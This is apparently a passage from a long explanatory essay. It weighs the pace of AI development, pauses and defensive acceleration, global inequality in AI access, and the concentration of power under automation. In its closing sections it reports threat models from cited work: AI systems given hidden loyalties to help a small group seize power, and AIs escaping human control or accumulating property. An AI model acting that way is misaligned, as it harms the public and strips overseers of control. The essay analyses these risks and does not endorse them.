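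A background risk of 1 per cent a year would mean a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century from causes other than AI, far above Ord's estimate. Ord's lower figure favours the longer waits, but 46 years is not a recommendation, because the calculation assumes that safety work stays equally productive for decades. McAleese notes that progress could slow once researchers have solved the easier problems. If development had stopped completely, they might also run out of things to learn from the existing models. Even in the first row, half of the improvement comes in the first ten years.

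The background risk must also include the chance that a less careful developer launches first, which could be much larger than the risk from war or disease. The calculation counts only humanity's survival, so it leaves out the people who would die of curable diseases during the wait. Bostrom includes them in a timing model he published in 2026.

### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general usually makes it less likely that humanity ever destroys itself. In their basic model, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. Some stages are dangerous because people have invented a weapon but not yet the defence against it, and faster progress shortens the time spent in each stage. If a stage carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, spending 20 years in it adds up to a risk of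 nearly 10 per cent, while spending five years in it adds up to about 2.5 per cent. A world that stopped at that stage permanently would face the same risk every year, making an eventual catastrophe almost certain.

A second reason is that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Danger might then rise as technology advances and fall once people can afford to deal with it, as pollution has done in some industrialising countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would then bring the decline sooner.

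In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed what someone would have to believe to draw the conclusion that AI development should go faster:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board.
- The danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or grows little more than proportionally with the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

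The middle condition looks doubtful for AGI, because much of the danger comes from building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of danger as a yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is one, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is two, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, so the total doubles. A developer that starts a new generation before finding the faults in the last one is closer to the second case. In the model, speed can still help indirectly by making people richer and more cautious, so the overall effect is uncertain.

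The condition about policymakers is hard to accept too. In one case in the slides, policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology moves. Humanity then has a chance of surviving indefinitely if progress is slow enough, but if technology advances too fast for policy to keep up, eventual catastrophe is certain. Laws on AI don't follow an exact schedule, but they take years to pass, and legislators can't easily double their pace. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner himself called it extremely risky to race through an intelligence explosion under pressure from international competition.

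The result is also narrower than a general case for acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it has no bearing on how strictly to regulate AI deployment or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, from December 2025, finds that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against stopping technological growth forever, but it leaves open whether AI is now advancing faster than the safest rate.

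### Could a pause backfire?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She reasoned that engineers make things safe by watching them go wrong and correcting them. A pause would have left alignment researchers with nothing better to test than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general system to experiment on, and in her opinion the theories they produced were mostly useless and sometimes misleading.

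Amodei agrees with her about 2023. The objection is weaker now, because developers plainly can't align their current models well enough, and studying those models would keep researchers busy for some time. It would grow stronger again during a ten-year pause. It applies less to pacing, since companies would keep training new models and researchers could study each one for longer.

Belrose also argues that a pause could make AI progress dangerously fast once it ended. Most proposals for a pause would restrict the training of AI but not the design of better chips. She notes that the computing power a given sum could buy had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this computing power at once, along with any better algorithms developed in the meantime. People in the field call this store of unused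 computing power a *hardware overhang*. AI capabilities might then advance too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes, and Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden advances of this kind. In *Pause For Thought*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarised the objection as being that a pause would replace gradual progress with sudden progress.

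How serious this is depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, two years of better chips would multiply the available computing power by about 1.7. Companies would keep buying chips too, so the true figure would be higher, but still far from 16. Belrose also argues that progress is gradual by default because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in capability than the last. If she is right, the computing power built up during a pause would bring diminishing gains, making the leap smaller.

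Governments could reduce the overhang by restricting chips as well as training, or by lifting the limits in steps. McAleese favours slowing hardware because cheap chips may let small teams that can't afford safety staff build a superintelligence. Belrose answers that chips have too many other uses for governments to restrict them easily, and that politicians would probably end a pause abruptly. She may be right about the politics, and if so, the overhang is a strong objection to a long halt with no plan for ending it, but a weaker one to a modest slowdown.

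She also expects less careful developers to catch up, because researchers who care little about safety would move to countries without a pause and some laboratories would carry on illegally. A worldwide pause might prevent this, but she fears that a global authority strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

Grace had questioned the assumption behind such arguments nine months earlier, using a simple model of two competing developers. In one version, unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into capability, and the cautious developer's safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps itself. If the cautious developer works only on safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 50 per cent to zero. On Grace's other assumptions it should still do so, because giving the rival's AGI half the possible safety benefit is worth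 more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. With different numbers, racing is the better choice in the model, and a rival might ignore safety research it hadn't done itself. Grace claimed only that people can't assume racing is safer. She thought the arguments could go either way on whether slow progress would be rougher and more dangerous than fast progress.

### Changing the order of inventions

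All these arguments are about the speed of technology as a whole. In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. For AI, that could mean moving money and researchers from making models more capable to inspecting, testing and containing them. This approach also avoids a problem with rushing to build superintelligence before anyone invents worse biological weapons. McAleese points out that rushing would leave less time to align the superintelligence. If people also slowed work on the weapons, researchers could take more time on alignment without adding to the danger from those weapons.

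In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to care about the order in which inventions arrive. Physical limits will eventually stop economic growth, so people in the distant future will be about equally rich whether growth was fast or slow in this century. It will matter much more to them whether the dangerous inventions came before the protective ones.

Alignment work is hard to tell apart from capability work. Belrose considers the two almost inseparable and gives the example of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers did this to make the models helpful and harmless, and it made them safer but also turned them into products that millions of people wanted. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built could presumably also look for ways to raise capability scores. Some safety work is easier to classify, such as making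 a testing environment more secure, which does little to make the model inside it more capable.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in answer to e/acc. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and air filters against pandemics, software mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and tools that help readers judge disputed claims online. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin distrusts plans that need a central authority to decide who may have a dangerous technology, so he prefers defences that everyone can use.

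Defensive acceleration addresses Bengio's objection that many good AIs could still lose to a few bad ones if attack is easier than defence. Air filters, for example, would protect people from an engineered disease whether a terrorist or a rogue AI had released it. But they would not correct the AI's goals, and a system much more capable than its opponents might find an attack that nobody had prepared for. An AI might also design a better filter in an afternoon, but builders would need years to install it in schools and offices, so defensive acceleration would achieve more if frontier AI advanced slowly enough to give them that time.

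## How unequal is access to advanced AI, and does faster progress narrow the gap?

Waiting for better defences also means waiting for better AI. Supporters of faster development often compare AI with mobile phones, which began as luxuries and became cheap as firms competed to improve them. If AI follows the same path, each new model makes the previous one affordable to more people, and slower progress would make the poor wait longest. The argument assumes that price is the main barrier to access and that faster progress lowers prices.

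### Who uses AI?

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). It uses anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 147 economies and found that use rises strongly with national income. *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (Infobae, 2026) reports a world figure of 18.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The table combines that quarter with earlier figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North is roughly the world's rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

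| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, with use in the North growing more than twice as fast as in the South at the start of 2026. That is true in percentage points, but relative to their starting levels, the two grew almost equally over the year, by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South, and the South grew slightly faster in the latest quarter. A percentage-point gap usually widens while a technology is new, even if everyone eventually gets it. These figures therefore don't show that the South is either catching up or falling permanently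 behind. At the past year's pace, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level.

Access looks much more equal when measured by where users live. *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years and that nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries. Microsoft's averages imply that about four in five working-age people live in the South, which gives it a similar share of users, about 68 per cent, despite a much lower rate of use. UNDP also reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, but only about 5 per cent do in many low-income countries.

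The United States has the leading AI laboratories, but in early 2026 it ranked 21st in AI use, at 31.3 per cent, behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent and Singapore at 63.4 per cent. South Africa ranked 46th at 23.1 per cent, two places above Japan, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026).

Microsoft's measure is crude. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that it counts a single visit to any of 19 tools the same as daily use. China's official statistics have put use there well above Microsoft's estimate of 16.4 per cent, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China.

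Anthropic's data cover how much people use AI as well as whether they have tried it, but only for Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is in proportion to population. In June 2026 Australia scored 6.40, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

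National averages can also hide a small group of heavy users. India's large AI market has so far changed little for most Indians. *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the country is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 in use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for over half of India's use, and 45 per cent of the tasks are software work.

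Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per head tends to have 0.7 per cent more Claude use per head. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per head. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that income predicts the gap in use between the richest and poorest countries, but not the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. This suggests that schools, networks or government policy can make a difference.

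Between August 2025 and February 2026, Claude use became more even across American states, where the same models were available at the same prices, but slightly more concentrated across countries, according to Anthropic (2026). The share of population-adjusted use in the top five states fell from 30 to 24 per cent, while the top 20 countries' share rose from 45 to 48 per cent. The gap between states narrowed more slowly than before.

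### Who can build it?

The means to build advanced AI are far more concentrated. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped the data centres where cloud companies rent out AI chips and found them in only a little over 30 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations use for AI work, so a country may host the chips without controlling them.

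In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, though the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency, found a similar concentration in corporate research spending, with 100 firms, mainly American and Chinese, accounting for 40 per cent of the world total.

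Faster progress widens the gap in access. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a run costs about 80 times as much after five years. No university's budget grows that fast, and few governments' research budgets do. Africa has an estimated 4.7 million software developers, according to IT-Online, so a shortage of programmers is not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

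Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let people build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that these models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This is the best evidence that fast progress at the frontier also helps others advance, because someone with a modest budget can start from a model that would have been the best in the world about four months earlier.

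A downloaded model still needs a machine, and the largest ones need a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing up to $2,500, could run models about as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. An American engineer can buy that card with a few weeks' pay, but in India, where income per head was $2,702 in 2025, it costs most of an average year's income. People can rent computing power instead, but most would rent it from the same American and Chinese companies.

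### Does a faster frontier make AI cheaper?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching an earlier model's score had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI compared prices per unit of text, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole test. The slower estimate is the better guide to what users pay, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can make an answer expensive even when the price per word is low.

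Even at that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two. Someone with a tenth of a richer user's budget could afford the same result 12 to 17 months later.

The number of users has grown quickly too. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is progress, but those countries started with very few users. A country where use rises from 1 to 3 per cent of the population has tripled its users. One that goes from 40 to 50 per cent has grown by only a quarter, but has added five times as large a share of its population.

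This evidence doesn't show whether prices would still fall if progress at the frontier slowed. Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better algorithms by looking at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They found that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year. Engineers could keep finding such efficiencies, and chip makers could keep improving chips, even if nobody trained a more capable model.

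But frontier models also help developers make cheaper ones. They often train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and competition at the frontier funds many of the data centres that serve ordinary users. Slower progress at the frontier would therefore probably slow the fall in prices somewhat, though there is little evidence that prices would stop falling. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which is a major gap in the argument that faster progress widens access.

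Meanwhile, the best systems have not become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on hard tests came from using more expensive models. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription, when its standard paid plan cost $20. A year of the $200 plan costs $2,400, which is nearly all of an average annual income in India but under 3 per cent of one in the United States. Companies can charge less in poorer countries, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a basic paid plan. That gave more people access to a good model, but not to the one that cost $200 a month.

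Higher-paid work also tends to make more use of the strongest models. Among Claude's users, Anthropic found that 34 per cent of software developers' tasks ran on Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, compared with 12 per cent of tutors' tasks. In automated business use, the share of work sent to Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the task's hourly wage. Improvements in the best models therefore reach highly paid work first, although this is a sensible way to spend money and some tutoring questions hardly need a better model.

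### What keeps people out when AI is cheap?

People who can't get online can't use even a free chatbot. Microsoft reports that 90.1 per cent of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the Global South. The figures for access to electricity are 98.1 and 88.9 per cent, and those for basic digital skills are 70.1 and 48.2 per cent. Nearly four billion people lack at least one of the basics for using AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

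Part of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from unequal internet access. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 7. The result is approximate because the figures cover slightly different age groups. More than a third of the gap therefore depends on cables, masts and power stations rather than on the quality or price of AI models, and this infrastructure improves at its own speed regardless of progress in AI.

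Newer models have narrowed the language gap more than other gaps in access. Older systems worked far better in English, partly because they had learned from much more English text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent on a broad knowledge test in English and 50 per cent in Japanese. GPT-4o cut that 20-point gap to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in Japanese, two points higher than in English.

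Use then rose steeply in Asia. Between June 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43 per cent in South Korea, 36 per cent in Thailand and 34 per cent in Japan. Microsoft considers better language skills one of the main causes, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. This supports the case for faster progress more directly than falling prices do, because people gained access through a more capable model. However, the evidence is only that use rose after the models improved, and Japan's government was also promoting AI over the same months.

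Japan and South Korea are also rich countries whose people have put huge amounts of text online. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. AI use in Laos has since been among the fastest-growing in percentage terms, so the disadvantage isn't fixed. IT-Online reports that many African languages remain scarce in the data that developers train on. Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub are collecting more through the LINGUA Africa project. People have to record and check this data, and a larger training run is a poor substitute for it.

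### What happened with earlier technologies?

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how long 25 technologies took to reach different countries over two centuries, and how intensively people used them afterwards. The average delay between invention and arrival fell from more than a century for steam and motor ships to a decade or less for the internet, and it fell most in poor countries. But poor countries have ended up using newer technologies less intensively, relative to rich ones, than they did older technologies.

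A country with a few thousand telephones has adopted the telephone, but its economy benefits less than that of a country where every office has several. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that slow arrival of technologies and low intensity of use explain 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. Slow arrival mattered more in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth. UNDP uses the same history as a warning, noting that there was almost no income gap between regions in 1800, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived much longer.

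AI fits the first half of the pattern better than any earlier technology, since chatbots reached most countries within months of their launch. The 46-fold difference between Australia and Haiti and the growing share of the top 20 countries are early signs of the second half. But the evidence covers only a few years and, for intensity, a single company's product. AI might still break the pattern because it needs less local equipment than a railway or an electric motor. A person with a phone can use a data centre on another continent. UNDP accepts that poor countries might leapfrog older stages of development, but expects the gaps to grow unless governments act (*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, 2025).

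### Does access help the people who have least?

Experiments with older models have had mixed results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines. The workers' employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, suggested replies during customer chats. Workers with access solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. In an earlier version of the study, the gain was 34 per cent for the least skilled and newest workers, while the best workers barely became faster and the quality of their replies dropped slightly. The assistant had been trained on past conversations, so it could suggest to other workers what the best ones tended to say.

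*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study by Martín De Simone and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria. The trial offered secondary-school students six weeks of after-school English sessions, where they used Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control group's, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students at every level gained, but girls and students who had started with better marks gained more.

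Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) reports no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by just over 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups asked for advice about equally often, but the struggling owners brought harder problems, and the advice they followed seems to have hurt them.

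Access without guidance can also harm learning. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025) let one group practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. These students solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the control group, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld answers, largely prevented this harm.

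The trials suggest that weaker users gain from tools built for their task but may gain nothing when they have to work out what to ask. None of the trials tested a recent model. Faster progress would help struggling shopkeepers if a better model gave them sound advice on the hard questions that GPT-4 couldn't handle, but such a model might equally give successful shopkeepers even better advice.

Newer, non-experimental evidence from Claude usage suggests that early users keep an advantage. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was 3 points between people doing the same kind of task, and 4 after also adjusting for factors such as country and choice of model. Experienced users may have learned by practice, in which case countries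 that start late will be behind in skill as well as in number of users. But early users may have been more able to begin with, people who got poor results may have left, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

### Can one gap close while another opens?

There are two gaps in access to AI, one in capabilities that are a year or two old and one at the frontier. The first is closing for anyone with a phone, an internet connection and a language the models handle well. If prices keep falling at Gundlach's rate, a capability that only large companies could afford in 2025 will cost very little by 2028.

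The gap at the frontier depends on how far others lag in time and how fast the leaders are improving. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag is a gap of roughly 5 points, and someone using a year-old model is 14 points behind. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lags stayed the same, everyone would have better AI than before, but both gaps would double. They would narrow only if the lags fell by more than half. The true gap may be even larger because of unreleased models.

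Which gap matters more depends on the task. A farmer identifying a crop disease needs a model that is good enough, and loses nothing if a bank has a better one. The owner of a small investment fund competes with the bank, so an improved model may still leave her worse off if the bank's has improved more. The same is true of attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Competitive uses are growing. Anthropic found that sales outreach and market monitoring and trading had each at least doubled their share of automated business use between November 2025 and February 2026.

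Slowing frontier AI development would therefore most help people who compete with the owners of the leading models, provided that developers behind the frontier kept advancing. They could do so for a while with cheaper chips, better algorithms and existing models. But many of them progress partly by learning from the leaders' newest models, and they would eventually run out of things to copy. The third of people in the Global South who are offline would gain little from faster or slower progress until they had internet access.

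## Why might unequal access be the greater danger?

People who think unequal access is the greater danger expect AI to do most of the work that people now do, and they doubt that anyone without a stake in AI would keep an income or any political influence. In their scenarios, the owners of AI take most of the income, governments and firms stop needing the public, or a small group seizes power. Any of these could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

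### How could the owners of AI end up with most of the income?

American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive property. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why the split has been so stable. A carpenter has little use for a tenth hammer, so hammers earn less as the rich accumulate them, while carpenters become relatively scarce and their wages rise. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that accumulation by the rich makes inequality grow until a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right once capital can produce goods without workers.

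The argument turns on a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, σ is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers. In a standard model, capital income divided by labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. As an illustration, suppose that owners start with 40 per cent of income and capital per worker then grows:

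| Elasticity (σ) | Owners' share after fourfold growth | Owners' share after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | under 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 87% |
| 5 | 67% | 96% |

Most estimates for today's economy put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, well below one, so accumulating capital helps workers. Trammell and Patel expect capable AI and robots to push σ above one. Accumulating capital would then raise the owners' share of income, eventually to almost all of it.

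That would matter less if everyone owned some capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, typically their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help to make robots. Small savers also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If the rich went on saving more and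 earning higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

Poor countries could lose the advantage that has helped them most, their low wages. A clothing company builds a factory where wages are low, and the workers become more productive once they have its machines. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that automation threatens this route to development, because low wages won't attract factories if robots can do the sewing anywhere. Incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country already had, so a country with a fiftieth of another's capital per person would continue to earn about a fiftieth as much per person. Oil or minerals would rarely make up for this, since natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in *Converging to Convergence* (2021) that poor countries have on average grown faster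 than rich ones only since about 2000, so Trammell and Patel's estimate of about 75 years is generous. AI could therefore end the catch-up after barely a generation.

Technology may not adapt to poor countries' needs either. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) reports the argument that rich countries have no reason to invest in technology that employs many workers, because their labour is expensive. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that countries with weak institutions would also find it hardest to cope with the disruption.

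The economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of this, but not that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this happens only if machines replace people perfectly at every task, or if capital keeps growing without limit. Investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so investors need a higher return to recover their money, and accumulation might stop with owners receiving 60 or 70 per cent of income. Albrecht is probably right that zero is an extreme case, but labour's share would still halve if owners took 70 per cent, and most people have little other income.

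A smaller share need not mean lower pay. In the model behind the table, wages rise in every row because workers have more machines to use and the whole economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different path, in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Which path wages follow depends on whether some valuable work remains that only people can do, and data from today's economy cannot settle that.

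In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz challenges Trammell and Patel by asking why people would still own the capital if AI surpassed them at everything. He argues that the best investors would be AIs, which would end up with nearly all property if the law let them own it. He also quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks such an AI is more likely to escape human control than to keep respecting the property laws of 2025. Their objection replaces one danger, inequality among people, with another, the loss of control that worries Bengio and Yudkowsky.

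### What happens when the powerful no longer need people?

Wages also give people leverage. A worker can strike, and a government that depends on income tax has to keep its citizens productive. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that AGI would end this dependence. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A ruler who can sell oil needs few workers beyond engineers and soldiers, so he has little reason to pay for schools or put up with elections. Drago and Laine think AGI could lead governments in every country to neglect their people in the same way.

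Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through voting and boycotts for example, and partly because both need human labour to function. The second protection is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Even dictators need clerks to work and people to pay taxes, and states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

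This protection can be lost without anyone planning it. A firm that lets AI make its investment decisions acts faster than a rival where people check each one, so the rival must do the same or fail. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. As people earn less, the state gets more of its revenue from taxing AI companies and gives more weight to what those companies want. The companies can spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that would keep people in their jobs. An attempt to protect people in one part of society therefore meets pressure from the others.

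People might live comfortably while having less and less influence over where the economy goes. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and distinguish it from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can't secure even basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate traditional art and have stronger links between tribes but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying some necessities because people can no longer pay for them.

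The resource curse has exceptions. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it put much of the proceeds into a public fund. This suggests that a democracy could survive after it stopped depending on workers if it acted in time, though other countries still needed their workers when Norway made its choices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled for a long time, much of the economy would still need people, and political institutions would have time to adapt.

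Trammell and Patel also doubt that democracy would fall with wages. People can have power because others need them or because they could do serious damage if ignored, and the second kind of power might remain widespread. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now have to get at the gym, and suggest that societies could likewise find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared. Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes with approval, replies that people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink along with their share of capital. Even if he is wrong, a political order that depends on the public's ability to do damage sounds unpleasant and unstable. The gym comparison is more persuasive as a warning that people would have to start this work before they lost their power.

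### Could a small group seize power outright?

Past coups have needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the coup collapsed within days after an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People who run an AI project could also give its systems a hidden loyalty that persists when other institutions come to rely on them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than everyone else's. Forethought's summary of the work, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most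 likely to attempt a coup.

The last of these dangers depends most directly on pace. A laboratory that keeps its best model private for six months has a modest advantage if progress is slow, but possibly a decisive one if AI has begun to speed up AI research. More equal use of ordinary chatbots would do little to reduce this danger. The public would need to know what the leading systems can do, and no single person should be able to command them without others noticing.

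This argument is still about what could become possible. No government has fallen to an AI-enabled coup, and armies don't yet let software decide whom to obey. Rival companies and agencies also watch one another, and plotters would have to trust their AI with everything. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that such trust would be rash, since developers can't yet be sure what their agents will do. This unreliability offers some protection, but it disappears as alignment improves, because an AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would be safer in some ways but also more useful for a coup.

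### When would inequality become an existential catastrophe?

A permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. By that standard, whether people can still change their society matters more than how unequal it is.

A successful coup would be an existential catastrophe if the new rulers could never lose power. Earlier tyrannies ended because the ruler died, his guards changed sides, a foreign army invaded or the economy failed. Advanced AI might weaken each of these limits. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. A regime that also controlled the only advanced military would have few enemies to fear. Their argument is about technical feasibility, though,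 and rulers might still quarrel or change their minds.

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe, even without a tyrant. They count the permanent loss of people's ability to direct resources as an enormous loss of potential, whether or not living standards fall.

Extreme inequality of income is a harder case. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and never aged, even if other people owned galaxies. If everyone else's wealth were secure and politics stayed open, few people would call that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. But Mowshowitz concedes that people often have good reason to fear inequality, because wealth turns into power.

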